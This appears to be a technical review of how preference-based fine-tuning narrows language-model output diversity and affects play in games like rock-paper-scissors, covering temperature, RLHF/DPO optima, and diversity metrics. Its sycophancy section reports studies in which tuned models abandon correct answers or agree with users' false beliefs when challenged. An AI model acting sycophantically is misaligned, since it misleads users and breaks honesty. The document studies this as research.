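# How preference-based fine-tuning affects output diversity and strategic behaviour in language models

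## What preference-based fine-tuning does and why variability matters in games

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it to predict text from the web, books and code, which produces a base model. They then put it through further stages, called post-training, that turn it into an assistant that answers questions. One of these stages, preference-based fine-tuning, uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Post-trained models tend to give much the same answer each time someone repeats a question, while base models' answers vary more. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of variety comes from the preference stage and how much harm it does. Games are useful for studying the harm because in some games a player with predictable moves will lose.

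### From probabilities to text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an early draw can affect everything that follows.

Temperature, written T, adjusts the probabilities from which the program draws each token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model playing rock-paper-scissors gives rock 60%, paper 30% and scissors 10%. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the program picks rock every time. Changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most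 likely, and a high temperature makes nonsense more likely as well as neglected good answers. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), found that higher temperature is only weakly correlated with novelty and more strongly correlated with incoherence.

Training, by contrast, changes the probabilities before temperature is applied. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the probability of the most likely token as models continued their own text. It averaged nearly 0.9 for the post-trained models and well below 0.7 for the base models.

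Researchers do not agree on standard sampling settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, uses a temperature of 0.6 and discards the least likely tokens. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) samples game moves from the full distribution at a temperature of 1.0. The same model will look more repetitive under the *Olmo 3* settings.

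### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a model after SFT replies that the capital is Paris.

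The next stage, preference-based fine-tuning, trains the model on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a rater chose. Two replies that Lambert uses to illustrate style would form such a pair. Both respond to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the situation stressful, then suggests a single practice run, a choice of one or two main points and some rest. The advice is nearly the same. If the rater picks the warm reply, the data record the choice but not the reason for it.

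Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a numerical score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by one point, it is about 73%. Once the reward model fits the raters' choices, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers usually add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from that of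 a reference model. For example, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used the SFT model as the reference in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the reference model's. Whichever method developers use, the model learns from comparisons between whole answers, whereas in SFT it learns to copy one answer token by token.

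The last stage in many recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer in mathematics is correct or a program passes its tests. Human preferences don't directly determine this reward. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand RLVR prompts. Other recipes order the stages differently. DeepSeek R1 returned to SFT after a long run of reinforcement learning and finished by mixing checkable rewards with preference rewards. Several 2026 models train separate specialists and then distil them into one model. In recipes like these, the preference stage may have no clear beginning or end.

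### Why raters may reward familiar and agreeable answers

Psychologists have found that people prefer familiar things and judge easily read text to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this tendency in preference data. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and measured how typical each answer's wording was by its probability under a base model. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, where zero would mean no bias. The paired answers could still differ in clarity, so part of the effect may be a reasonable preference for better prose. This hardly matters for output diversity, because when several answers are equally good, any consistent reward for typicality pushes the model towards the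 more typical ones, much as a lower temperature would.

The evidence that human raters prefer agreeable answers is weaker than its reputation suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three sets of human preference data by how far they went along with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. It also depends on who rates the answers and under what instructions. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries in the Community Alignment dataset favoured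 the less agreeable one by 2.3.

Still, optimisation can amplify a small bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light optimisation makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs if the starting model's answers that agree with those beliefs earn more reward on average than its answers that correct them. The increase is close to zero where the starting model almost never agrees with such beliefs.

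Preference-based fine-tuning can make a model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user disagrees, even without human raters. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong without giving a reason. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Much of the DPO data paired answers from a large model, labelled chosen, with answers from a small one, labelled rejected. The large model was far more likely than the small one to give in when challenged. When the researchers swapped the labels in that part of the data and trained on it, the rate fell to 0.6%. They found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user, so reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem.

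### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Always picking rock is a pure strategy, and it loses every round to an opponent who knows it and plays paper. In a mixed strategy, the player picks each move with a set probability.

Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who knows these probabilities expects to earn r − s per round with paper, s − p with rock and p − r with scissors. The three amounts add up to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can profit by playing that move. All are zero only when r, p and s are each one third. Two players who both use these probabilities are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

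The model with the 60–30–10 split would lose half a point per round to an opponent who knew its probabilities and kept playing paper. At a temperature of 0.5 the loss rises to about 0.76, and at 2 it falls to about 0.28. In their game experiments, West and Potts calculated the probability of each move by adding up the probabilities of all the next tokens that stand for it. A programmed opponent then played the best reply to the model's most likely move.

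Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability guarantees an average score of zero against any opponent. But it averages only zero even against a player who always picks rock, whom an attentive opponent would beat every time. Many games also have an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that no player randomizes. For example, two drivers who must each choose a side of the road do best to be completely predictable.

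### Updating beliefs

To take advantage of an opponent's habits, a player must first learn what they are. Bayes' rule gives the right degree of belief in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an opponent is a "rock-lover", who plays rock two thirds of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. Otherwise, the opponent plays each move one third of the time. The opponent plays rock. A rock-lover is twice as likely to do this, so the odds that the opponent is a rock-lover double from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. A second rock raises it to 50% and a third to 67%. Each doubling of the odds is an equal step on a logarithmic scale, which is why researchers often measure changes of belief in log-odds.

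The rule also limits how much a bare objection should change anyone's belief. If users say "that's wrong" equally often to correct and incorrect answers, the remark carries no information and the belief should not change.

### Four kinds of variability

The literature on output diversity often conflates random sampling of tokens, variety of content, deliberate randomisation between moves, and graded uncertainty about the world, although a model can have any of these without the others.

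Outputs can vary in wording but still have similar content. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from the Olmo 3 base model with stories from a version trained to reason before answering. Variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Varied content does not stop a player from being predictable in a game. A player who goes through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed rotation uses every move equally often but loses each round to any opponent who has noticed the pattern. West and Potts found a milder version of this problem when they asked models for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Random lists most often contained three repeats, and so did the base models' lists. For every post-trained model, the most common result was no repeats, which makes a list look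 more even but the next number easier to guess. A model can also randomise well without random tokens, since even at temperature zero it can call an ordinary random-number program and play the move it returns.

Graded uncertainty describes a player's beliefs and need not make their moves vary. Against the possible rock-lover, paper is the best reply at the start and after each of the three rocks. A player who follows Bayes' rule exactly will therefore play paper every time, even as their belief that the opponent is a rock-lover rises from 20% to 67%. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely should say 70% however often people ask. Conversely, a player who rolls a die to choose each move is impossible to predict but learns nothing.

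A model can therefore lose one kind of variability without losing another, though a single cause could still reduce several. Some measurements also fail to separate the kinds. If researchers treat a model's next-token probabilities as its beliefs, training that sharpens those probabilities will look like overconfidence, even if the model would output a sensible percentage when asked for one.

### Three claims and a problem of attribution

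Three claims need separate tests:

1. Preference-based fine-tuning narrows what models say.
2. The narrowing harms strategic play, or the prediction of how people play.
3. It harms the revision of beliefs on new evidence.

The second claim covers both playing and predicting because a model could do well at one and badly at the other. Which type of model predicts people better also depends on the game. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that base models predict people better in games of many rounds, while post-trained models predict them better in one-shot textbook games.

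The most common experiment compares a base model with its final, post-trained version. Any difference between them could come from SFT, the preference stage, RLVR or some combination, and these stages can have opposite effects. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model of *Olmo 3*, the score on a test of chat quality rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell to 74.2 after RLVR. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

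Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety of meaning, but SFT and DPO contributed differently to the loss. In the reasoning version, SFT accounted for 62 percentage points of the loss and DPO for 4. In the version that answers directly, SFT accounted for 38 points and DPO for 23. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed this difference.

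A fairer test of the preference stage compares the checkpoints saved just before and just after it, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The result still depends on the data as well as the method. Blank and colleagues found that the official DPO step of Tülu 3 slightly reduced the rate at which the model gave way to users, while DPO from the same starting checkpoint on pairs of answers from one large and one small model more than doubled it. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, they also trained by plain imitation on only the chosen answers from the Olmo 3 preference set. This produced less than half the increase that DPO had caused.

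## How diversity and predictability are measured

Whether training appears to have narrowed a model's answers can depend on how researchers define a difference between two answers. In the Olmo 3 stories, for example, wording became more varied while meaning became less varied. The choice of measure also matters in games, because a model can use every move equally often and still be easy to predict.

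### Comparing texts

Most studies sample several answers to one prompt, score how much they differ and average the scores over many prompts. The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If a set of answers contains T n-grams, of which U are different, then U/T is a rough measure of variety in wording. It penalises long answers, because common words recur as a text grows. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) replaces T with the number of different items that T random draws from a vocabulary of V tokens would produce on average:

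EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Karouzos and colleagues compute this for runs of one to five tokens and take the average. The adjustment is often small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 16 answers of 300 tokens each, T is 4,800 and the expected number is about 4,690. At 50,000 tokens in total, the expected number is about 39,300, so the adjustment is larger. Real text repeats common words far more than random draws do, so long answers can still look less varied than short ones. EAD also does not measure meaning, so a model that rephrases one idea sixteen times can score highly.

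Researchers compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. It reflects only the differences that the embedding model encodes, so Karouzos and colleagues add a second embedding model, built for code, when they compare programs.

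Contradiction scores come from a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average this over both directions, and subtract the mean over all pairs from 1. Answers that imply one another score near 0, unrelated answers near 1 and contradictory answers up to 2. Because the classifier learned from single sentences, the researchers match sentences by position, comparing the first with the first and the second with the second. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore appear unrelated. A high score can also come from either a model that gives several defensible opinions or one that is merely inconsistent.

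The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns similarities into an effective number of answers. For K answers, one writes all the similarities in a K-by-K table, divides every entry by K and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ, which sum to one. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

When answers are identical within each group and completely unrelated across groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers. The score is then the number of equal-sized groups that would be equally diverse.

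### Sixteen answers, two scores

Suppose 16 answers form two unrelated groups of 8, with identical answers inside each group. Of the 120 pairs, 64 contain one answer from each group. Those pairs have distance 1 and the rest have distance 0, so the mean distance is 64/120, or 0.53. The two nonzero eigenvalues are both one half, which gives a Vendi score of 2. If 15 answers are identical and one is unrelated, only 15 pairs have distance 1. The mean distance falls to 0.125, and the nonzero eigenvalues of 15/16 and 1/16 give a Vendi score of about 1.26.

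| 16 answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| 15 identical, one unrelated | 0.125 | 1.26 |
| Two unrelated groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four unrelated groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.7 |

*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that mean pairwise distance stays within a fixed interval, while the Vendi score can rise to the number of answers. Going from four groups to sixteen separate answers quadruples the Vendi score but adds only 0.20 to the mean distance. A study that reports only mean distance can therefore make a large loss of variety look small if the model was very diverse at first.

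The last row of the table shows a weakness of the Vendi score. Those answers form no groups, yet they score 2.7. Karouzos and colleagues describe the score as an effective number of modes, which may lead readers to picture two or three distinct kinds of answer when the answers are only loosely scattered. They warn that their Vendi scores and mean distances come from the same similarities, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

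*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into variety, balance and disparity. In the example, going from two groups to four increases variety, going from an 8–8 split to a 15–1 split reduces balance, and making the two groups more alike would reduce disparity. The researchers tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, changing one component at a time. Several did better on all three components than mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure. Graph Entropy, which links the items in a network and scores the network's structure, did best overall. This ranking may not hold for sets as small as 16 answers.

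Researchers can also choose how much weight to give rare answers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) defines versions of the score with different orders, and orders below 1 are more sensitive to rare groups. For the 15–1 split, order 0.5 gives about 1.48, the standard order of 1 gives 1.26 and order 2 gives 1.13. All three give exactly 2 for the even split.

### Comparing choices with a target

Moves in a game are easier to compare than stories, because two moves either match or they don't. There is often a target distribution too, which may come from the game's equilibrium or from an instruction such as "choose A with probability one third".

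Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. A rock-paper-scissors player with a 60–30–10 split is 0.27 from an even split, so a little over a quarter of its probability would have to move to other options to make the split even.

The chi-squared statistic sums, over all options, the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. If the 60–30–10 player makes 100 moves in exactly those proportions, the statistic is 38. After 1,000 moves it is 380, although the player's habits have not changed. A player who chooses each option with equal probability averages 2 in both cases. The statistic is therefore good at detecting a departure from the target, but it can be used to compare the sizes of departures only when the samples are equally large. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid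 numbers from every model in their test of single random numbers, so those scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from a smaller study.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer, which is 0.46 for the 60–30–10 player and 0.33 for an even one. Dividing the model's collision probability by the target's gives the collision ratio, which is 1.38 if the even player is the target. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than its target, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. The ratio can therefore detect excessive diversity, which measures without a target cannot do. However, a ratio of 1 does not prove that the model matches the target. If A and B are the only options, and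 the probability of A is 70% in the target but 30% in the model, both have a collision probability of 0.58, but the total variation distance between them is 0.4.

West and Potts also track the probability of a model's most likely move, which they call determinism. In rock-paper-scissors it ranges from one third to 1. It equals the chance that an opponent's best guess is correct, but the player's losses also depend on how often it plays the other two moves. The player that chooses 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors loses 0.5 points per round to constant paper. Swapping its paper and scissors percentages reduces the loss to 0.3, because the opponent's paper then meets scissors more often. The programmed opponent in their experiments responds only to the most likely move, so it can miss the best reply. Against 40% rock, 25% paper and 35% scissors, it would play paper and earn 0.05 points per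 round, while rock would earn 0.10.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) defines Nash distance as the straight-line distance from both players' observed move frequencies to the nearest equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player A wins a point from player B if the coins match and loses one if they differ, and at equilibrium both play heads half the time. If A always plays heads while B mixes evenly, the Nash distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The formula does not account for payoffs or the order in which moves were played.

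### Even frequencies and predictable moves

The order of a player's moves can matter more than their frequencies. Suppose player B alternates between heads and tails for 50 rounds. B's frequencies are 50–50, so total variation distance and chi-squared are both zero, and the Nash distance is also zero if A's frequencies are even. Yet an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round from then on.

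Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recorded such a game between two copies of Llama-3-70B at temperature zero. The copies alternated between heads and tails in step, so their coins always matched and Player A won all 50 rounds. The Nash distance was 0.000. Player A didn't need to outwit B, because B never abandoned the pattern they shared. At temperature zero, neither copy could have mixed its moves without an outside source of randomness.

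To find patterns like this, researchers can count how often a player repeats its last move. A player who mixes evenly and independently repeats it half the time, and one who alternates never does. Researchers can also check whether the totals are suspiciously even. Ten fair coin flips contain exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so a player who splits every set of ten moves evenly is balancing the totals rather than choosing each move independently. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) checked for both patterns in models that could see their own earlier choices.

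### Estimating exploitability

Exploitability measures the gain over the equilibrium payoff that an opponent can get from a player's predictability. The gain depends on which of the player's habits the opponent knows. The alternating player loses nothing on average to an opponent who knows only that half of its moves are heads, but it loses a full point per round to one who remembers its last move.

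If the exact probabilities are available, one can calculate the opponent's expected payoff from each possible reply and take the highest. A sample of moves is harder to use, because even a perfect randomiser produces uneven counts. In ten fair coin flips, the more common side comes up 6.2 times on average. An opponent who picked the best reply to those ten flips, and was then scored on the same ten, would seem to gain about 0.25 points per round, although the true expected gain is zero. With 40 flips, the false gain would still be about 0.13.

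Foster avoids this by splitting each prompt's replies into two random halves. He finds the opponent's best response on one half and scores it on the other. Against a true randomiser, the opponent's expected gain is zero, though a particular estimate can be negative by chance. With ten replies to a prompt, the opponent sees only five, so it may choose badly and earn less than an opponent who knew the exact probabilities. Foster therefore also reports bounds on what that fully informed opponent could gain. His estimates come from replies in separate conversations, so they would not detect a player who alternates from round to round.

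### Controls for a fair comparison

Prompts for post-trained chat models normally include markers that separate the user's message from the reply, while prompts for base models do not. Giving both models the same plain text keeps the input constant but takes the chat model outside its usual format. West and Potts's experiments give each model its native format, which reflects normal use, but some of the difference in results may then come from the format. Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which chat templates themselves caused diversity collapse. Running both comparisons shows how much the format contributes.

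The prompt should also not reveal the answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's matching-pennies prompt stated that the equilibrium was 50/50, so a model that chose both options equally often may have been following the description instead of working out a strategy.

A sound comparison uses the same temperature for every model and the same rule for discarding unlikely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6 throughout, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. This treats the models equally but doesn't show how the base model behaves at its usual setting. Testing several temperatures helps, but very high temperatures produce many unusable replies, and discarding those replies changes the sample. Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95% of the first batch of replies were valid.

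Wrong answers can inflate diversity, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. A model that stops making mistakes will then appear less diverse. Where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculate diversity twice, once for all answers and once for the correct ones. The second figure can favour the more accurate model, because a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of answers scored. If one model gets 8 of 16 answers right and another gets 15, their maximum scores are 8 and 15. Scoring equal numbers of correct answers from each model removes this bias. For stories and opinions, where no program can identify wrong answers, researchers need a separate measure of quality.

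The number of samples limits what a study can detect. If a reply has a 1% probability, a set of sixteen answers will miss it 85% of the time. With 120 replies to a problem, Foster's estimate of a 50% choice probability has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and with 480 replies about 4.5. He also calculates that, across the nine probabilities he asked models to follow, a perfect randomiser would show an average error of about 2.5 points with 120 replies each and 1.3 with 480. An observed error of that size is therefore not evidence that a model failed.

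### Option order and pooled results

Models often favour the first option listed, or a particular letter. Foster therefore wrote 12 versions of every problem, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the moves, and both listing orders. Each move comes first in half the versions, so a preference for the first position cannot favour either move overall.

Pooling replies from prompts that list the moves in different orders can make a deterministic model appear to randomise. When Gemma 4 31B reasoned about the symmetric version of Foster's matching-pennies game as the player who wants to match, it chose the first-listed move in all 1,440 replies. Half the prompts listed one move first and half the other, so each move's overall share was exactly 50%, as at equilibrium. But an opponent who knew the listing order could have predicted every choice and won every time.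 If someone shuffled the order at random and kept it secret, the opponent would face an even mixture, but the randomness would come from the shuffling rather than the model.

Measuring variation within each prompt before averaging over prompts solves this problem. Foster does this by reporting how often two replies to the same prompt agree, which is another use of the collision probability. If a model chooses evenly between two options, its replies agree 50% of the time. Gemma 4's replies agreed 100% of the time in this case, although pooling them across prompts would have given 50%.

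### Token probabilities and sampled replies

When a model answers with a single short move, researchers can read its strategy from the next-token probabilities, as West and Potts did. This gives the distribution over moves for that prompt without sampling error, but developers of closed models often withhold these probabilities.

The method works only if the model's next token is its move. Suppose a model gives "heads" 3%, "tails" 1% and the remaining 96% to openings such as "I" or "Let". Rescaling the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to one gives a 75–25 split, although the model would begin its reply with one of those words only 4% of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos rescale the probabilities of two action words in this way when they study a model's internals. The result describes the balance between the two words, and it represents actual play better when their total probability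 before rescaling is higher.

When a model reasons before answering, its next-token probabilities are a poor guide to its strategy. The first token after the prompt begins the reasoning, so its probabilities do not describe the move. By the end of the reasoning, the model has usually settled on a move, so the probabilities of the moves are close to 0 and 1. If half of a model's chains of reasoning end in heads and half in tails, the model looks deterministic after any one of them, even though it plays each move about half the time across many replies. The probability of a move is an average over all the reasoning the model might write, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling many complete replies.

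Long reasoning can also hit the limit on reply length. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3.8 27B failed to finish 285 of 3,024 replies in Foster's game. Nearly all the unfinished replies were in versions where one prize was larger than the rest. Discarding them could have skewed the results for those versions, so Foster doubled the limit.

Researchers who measure the diversity of text must decide whether to count a model's reasoning as part of its answer. Karouzos and colleagues remove the reasoning before scoring, so a model that reaches the same answer through sixteen different chains of reasoning gets a low diversity score.

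## What the training objective predicts

RLHF and DPO are based on an objective that has an exact solution. One can use that solution to calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer, and therefore how much variety the objective itself removes, without measuring a real model.

### Solving for the best model

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the π that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty:

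J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into J gives

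J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π and the second is never positive, so J is largest when π equals π*. The best model's probabilities are therefore the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

When comparing two answers, Z cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer A to B with probability p, then exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals p/(1 − p). The odds between the two answers after training are therefore

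new odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

DPO has the same optimum, because its loss comes from this equation.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and raters prefer A 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 1, the trained model also gives A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

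| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β values from different studies are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale. The table uses the Bradley–Terry scale.

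### An illustration in rock-paper-scissors

In a hypothetical example, a reference model plays rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. Raters who compare single moves favour rock over either other move 55% of the time and have no preference between paper and scissors. At β = 0.1, the odds of rock against either other move rise from 1 to (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4. The model then plays rock about 79% of the time, and paper and scissors about 10.6% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 79% of rounds and loses 10.6%, for a net gain of about 0.68 points per round. At β = 1, with the same preferences, the model would play rock about 38% of the time and lose about 0.07 points per round to that opponent.

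The formula can also predict a gain in variety. If the reference model calls heads 90% of the time and raters favour tails 55% of the time, then at β = 0.1 the share of heads falls to about 55%. Training narrows the choice if raters prefer the option the reference model already favours, or if they prefer the other option and training shifts the odds so far that the tuned model favours it more heavily than the reference model favoured the first.

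### Majorities and noisy raters

Slocum and colleagues read p as the share of a population that prefers an answer. They prove that, with two possible answers, the optimal probability of each is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), which is the odds formula in another form. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference model gives both equally often, a model trained at β = 0.1 gives the minority's answer about once in a million replies.

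Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to differences unrelated to opinions. A writer with no strong preference between two synonyms will use both, but they argue that the optimal model would choose one nearly all the time. The table shows that this depends on β and the strength of the raters' preference. A 51–49 preference produces a 60–40 split at β = 0.1 and a 98–2 split at β = 0.01. If raters are exactly indifferent, the model keeps the reference model's ratio.

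Another of the paper's examples is a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, although raters prefer synthetic solutions 60% of the time and coordinate solutions 40% of the time. A model that chose methods in those proportions would almost always try coordinates at least once in 16 independent attempts. A model fine-tuned at β = 0.1, from a reference model that uses both methods equally often, would do so only about 24% of the time.

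Sharpening can also be useful. Raters in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used disagree 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement is probably noise. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest make a mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that matches the raters' error rate. However, the formula gives the same result when the other 40% sincerely hold a different view.

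Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, which may seem odd, because the penalty is what keeps the model near a varied reference. Their reasoning is that the penalty does two jobs with one coefficient:

−KL(π, π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y) over the model's answers

Entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are, and the other term rewards answers that were already likely under the reference model. Lowering β to let the model learn more from the raters also reduces the reward for spreading out. Removing the penalty altogether would reduce diversity further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if raters split 51–49 and training maximises reward alone, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time.

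*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same identity to conclude that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows that every answer with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. This is correct and compatible with Slocum and colleagues' result, because a probability of one in a million is still nonzero. But an opponent in a game can exploit a player who makes the same move 99.9999% of the time almost as well as one who always makes it.

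### Preference collapse from a skewed reference

At β = 1, a model trained from a reference that gives two answers equally often will give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. Xiao and colleagues show that an uneven reference skews this result, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose the reference gives A 99 times for every time it gives B, while 80% of raters prefer B. The trained model's odds are 99 × (0.2/0.8), or about 25 to 1 in favour of A, so it would still give A about 96% of the time. As the reference's probability of giving A approaches 100%, so does the trained model's, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

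A large β preserves the reference model's bias, while a small one exaggerates the raters' majority. With the same raters and reference model, β = 0.1 would make the model give A about once in 10,000 replies. Tuning β alone therefore cannot in general make the model match the raters. Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence, which also measures distance from the reference, does not solve this. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the target itself is biased.

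Xiao and colleagues tested whether such skewed references occur in practice by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculating how the reference model divided its probability between the two. The split was often close to 100–0, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that answer length is partly responsible. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if each extra token has a probability of 0.7, ten more tokens make an answer about 35 times less likely.

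This calculation may overstate the problem for content, because it compares two exact strings and a model can express one opinion in many strings. A long answer has many near-copies that say the same thing, each improbable. If all the wordings of an opinion earn the same reward, the odds formula applies to their combined probability, which could be fairly even across opinions even if the probabilities of individual strings are not.

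Golz and colleagues (2025) showed that, when users disagree, the average satisfaction RLHF delivers can fall exponentially far below the best achievable. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, attributes this shortfall to a mismatch between the distribution that generated the preference data and the reference model, rather than to RLHF itself. However, average satisfaction does not measure output diversity, because a model with no diversity could please most users by always giving the most popular answer.

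### Why common settings favour a single peak

Machine-learning researchers often attribute lost diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. As Lambert describes the usual intuition, SFT minimises the forward divergence, which penalises a model for missing any part of the target, so the model spreads out. Reinforcement learning instead minimises the reverse divergence, which allows a model to settle on one high-reward region and ignore the rest.

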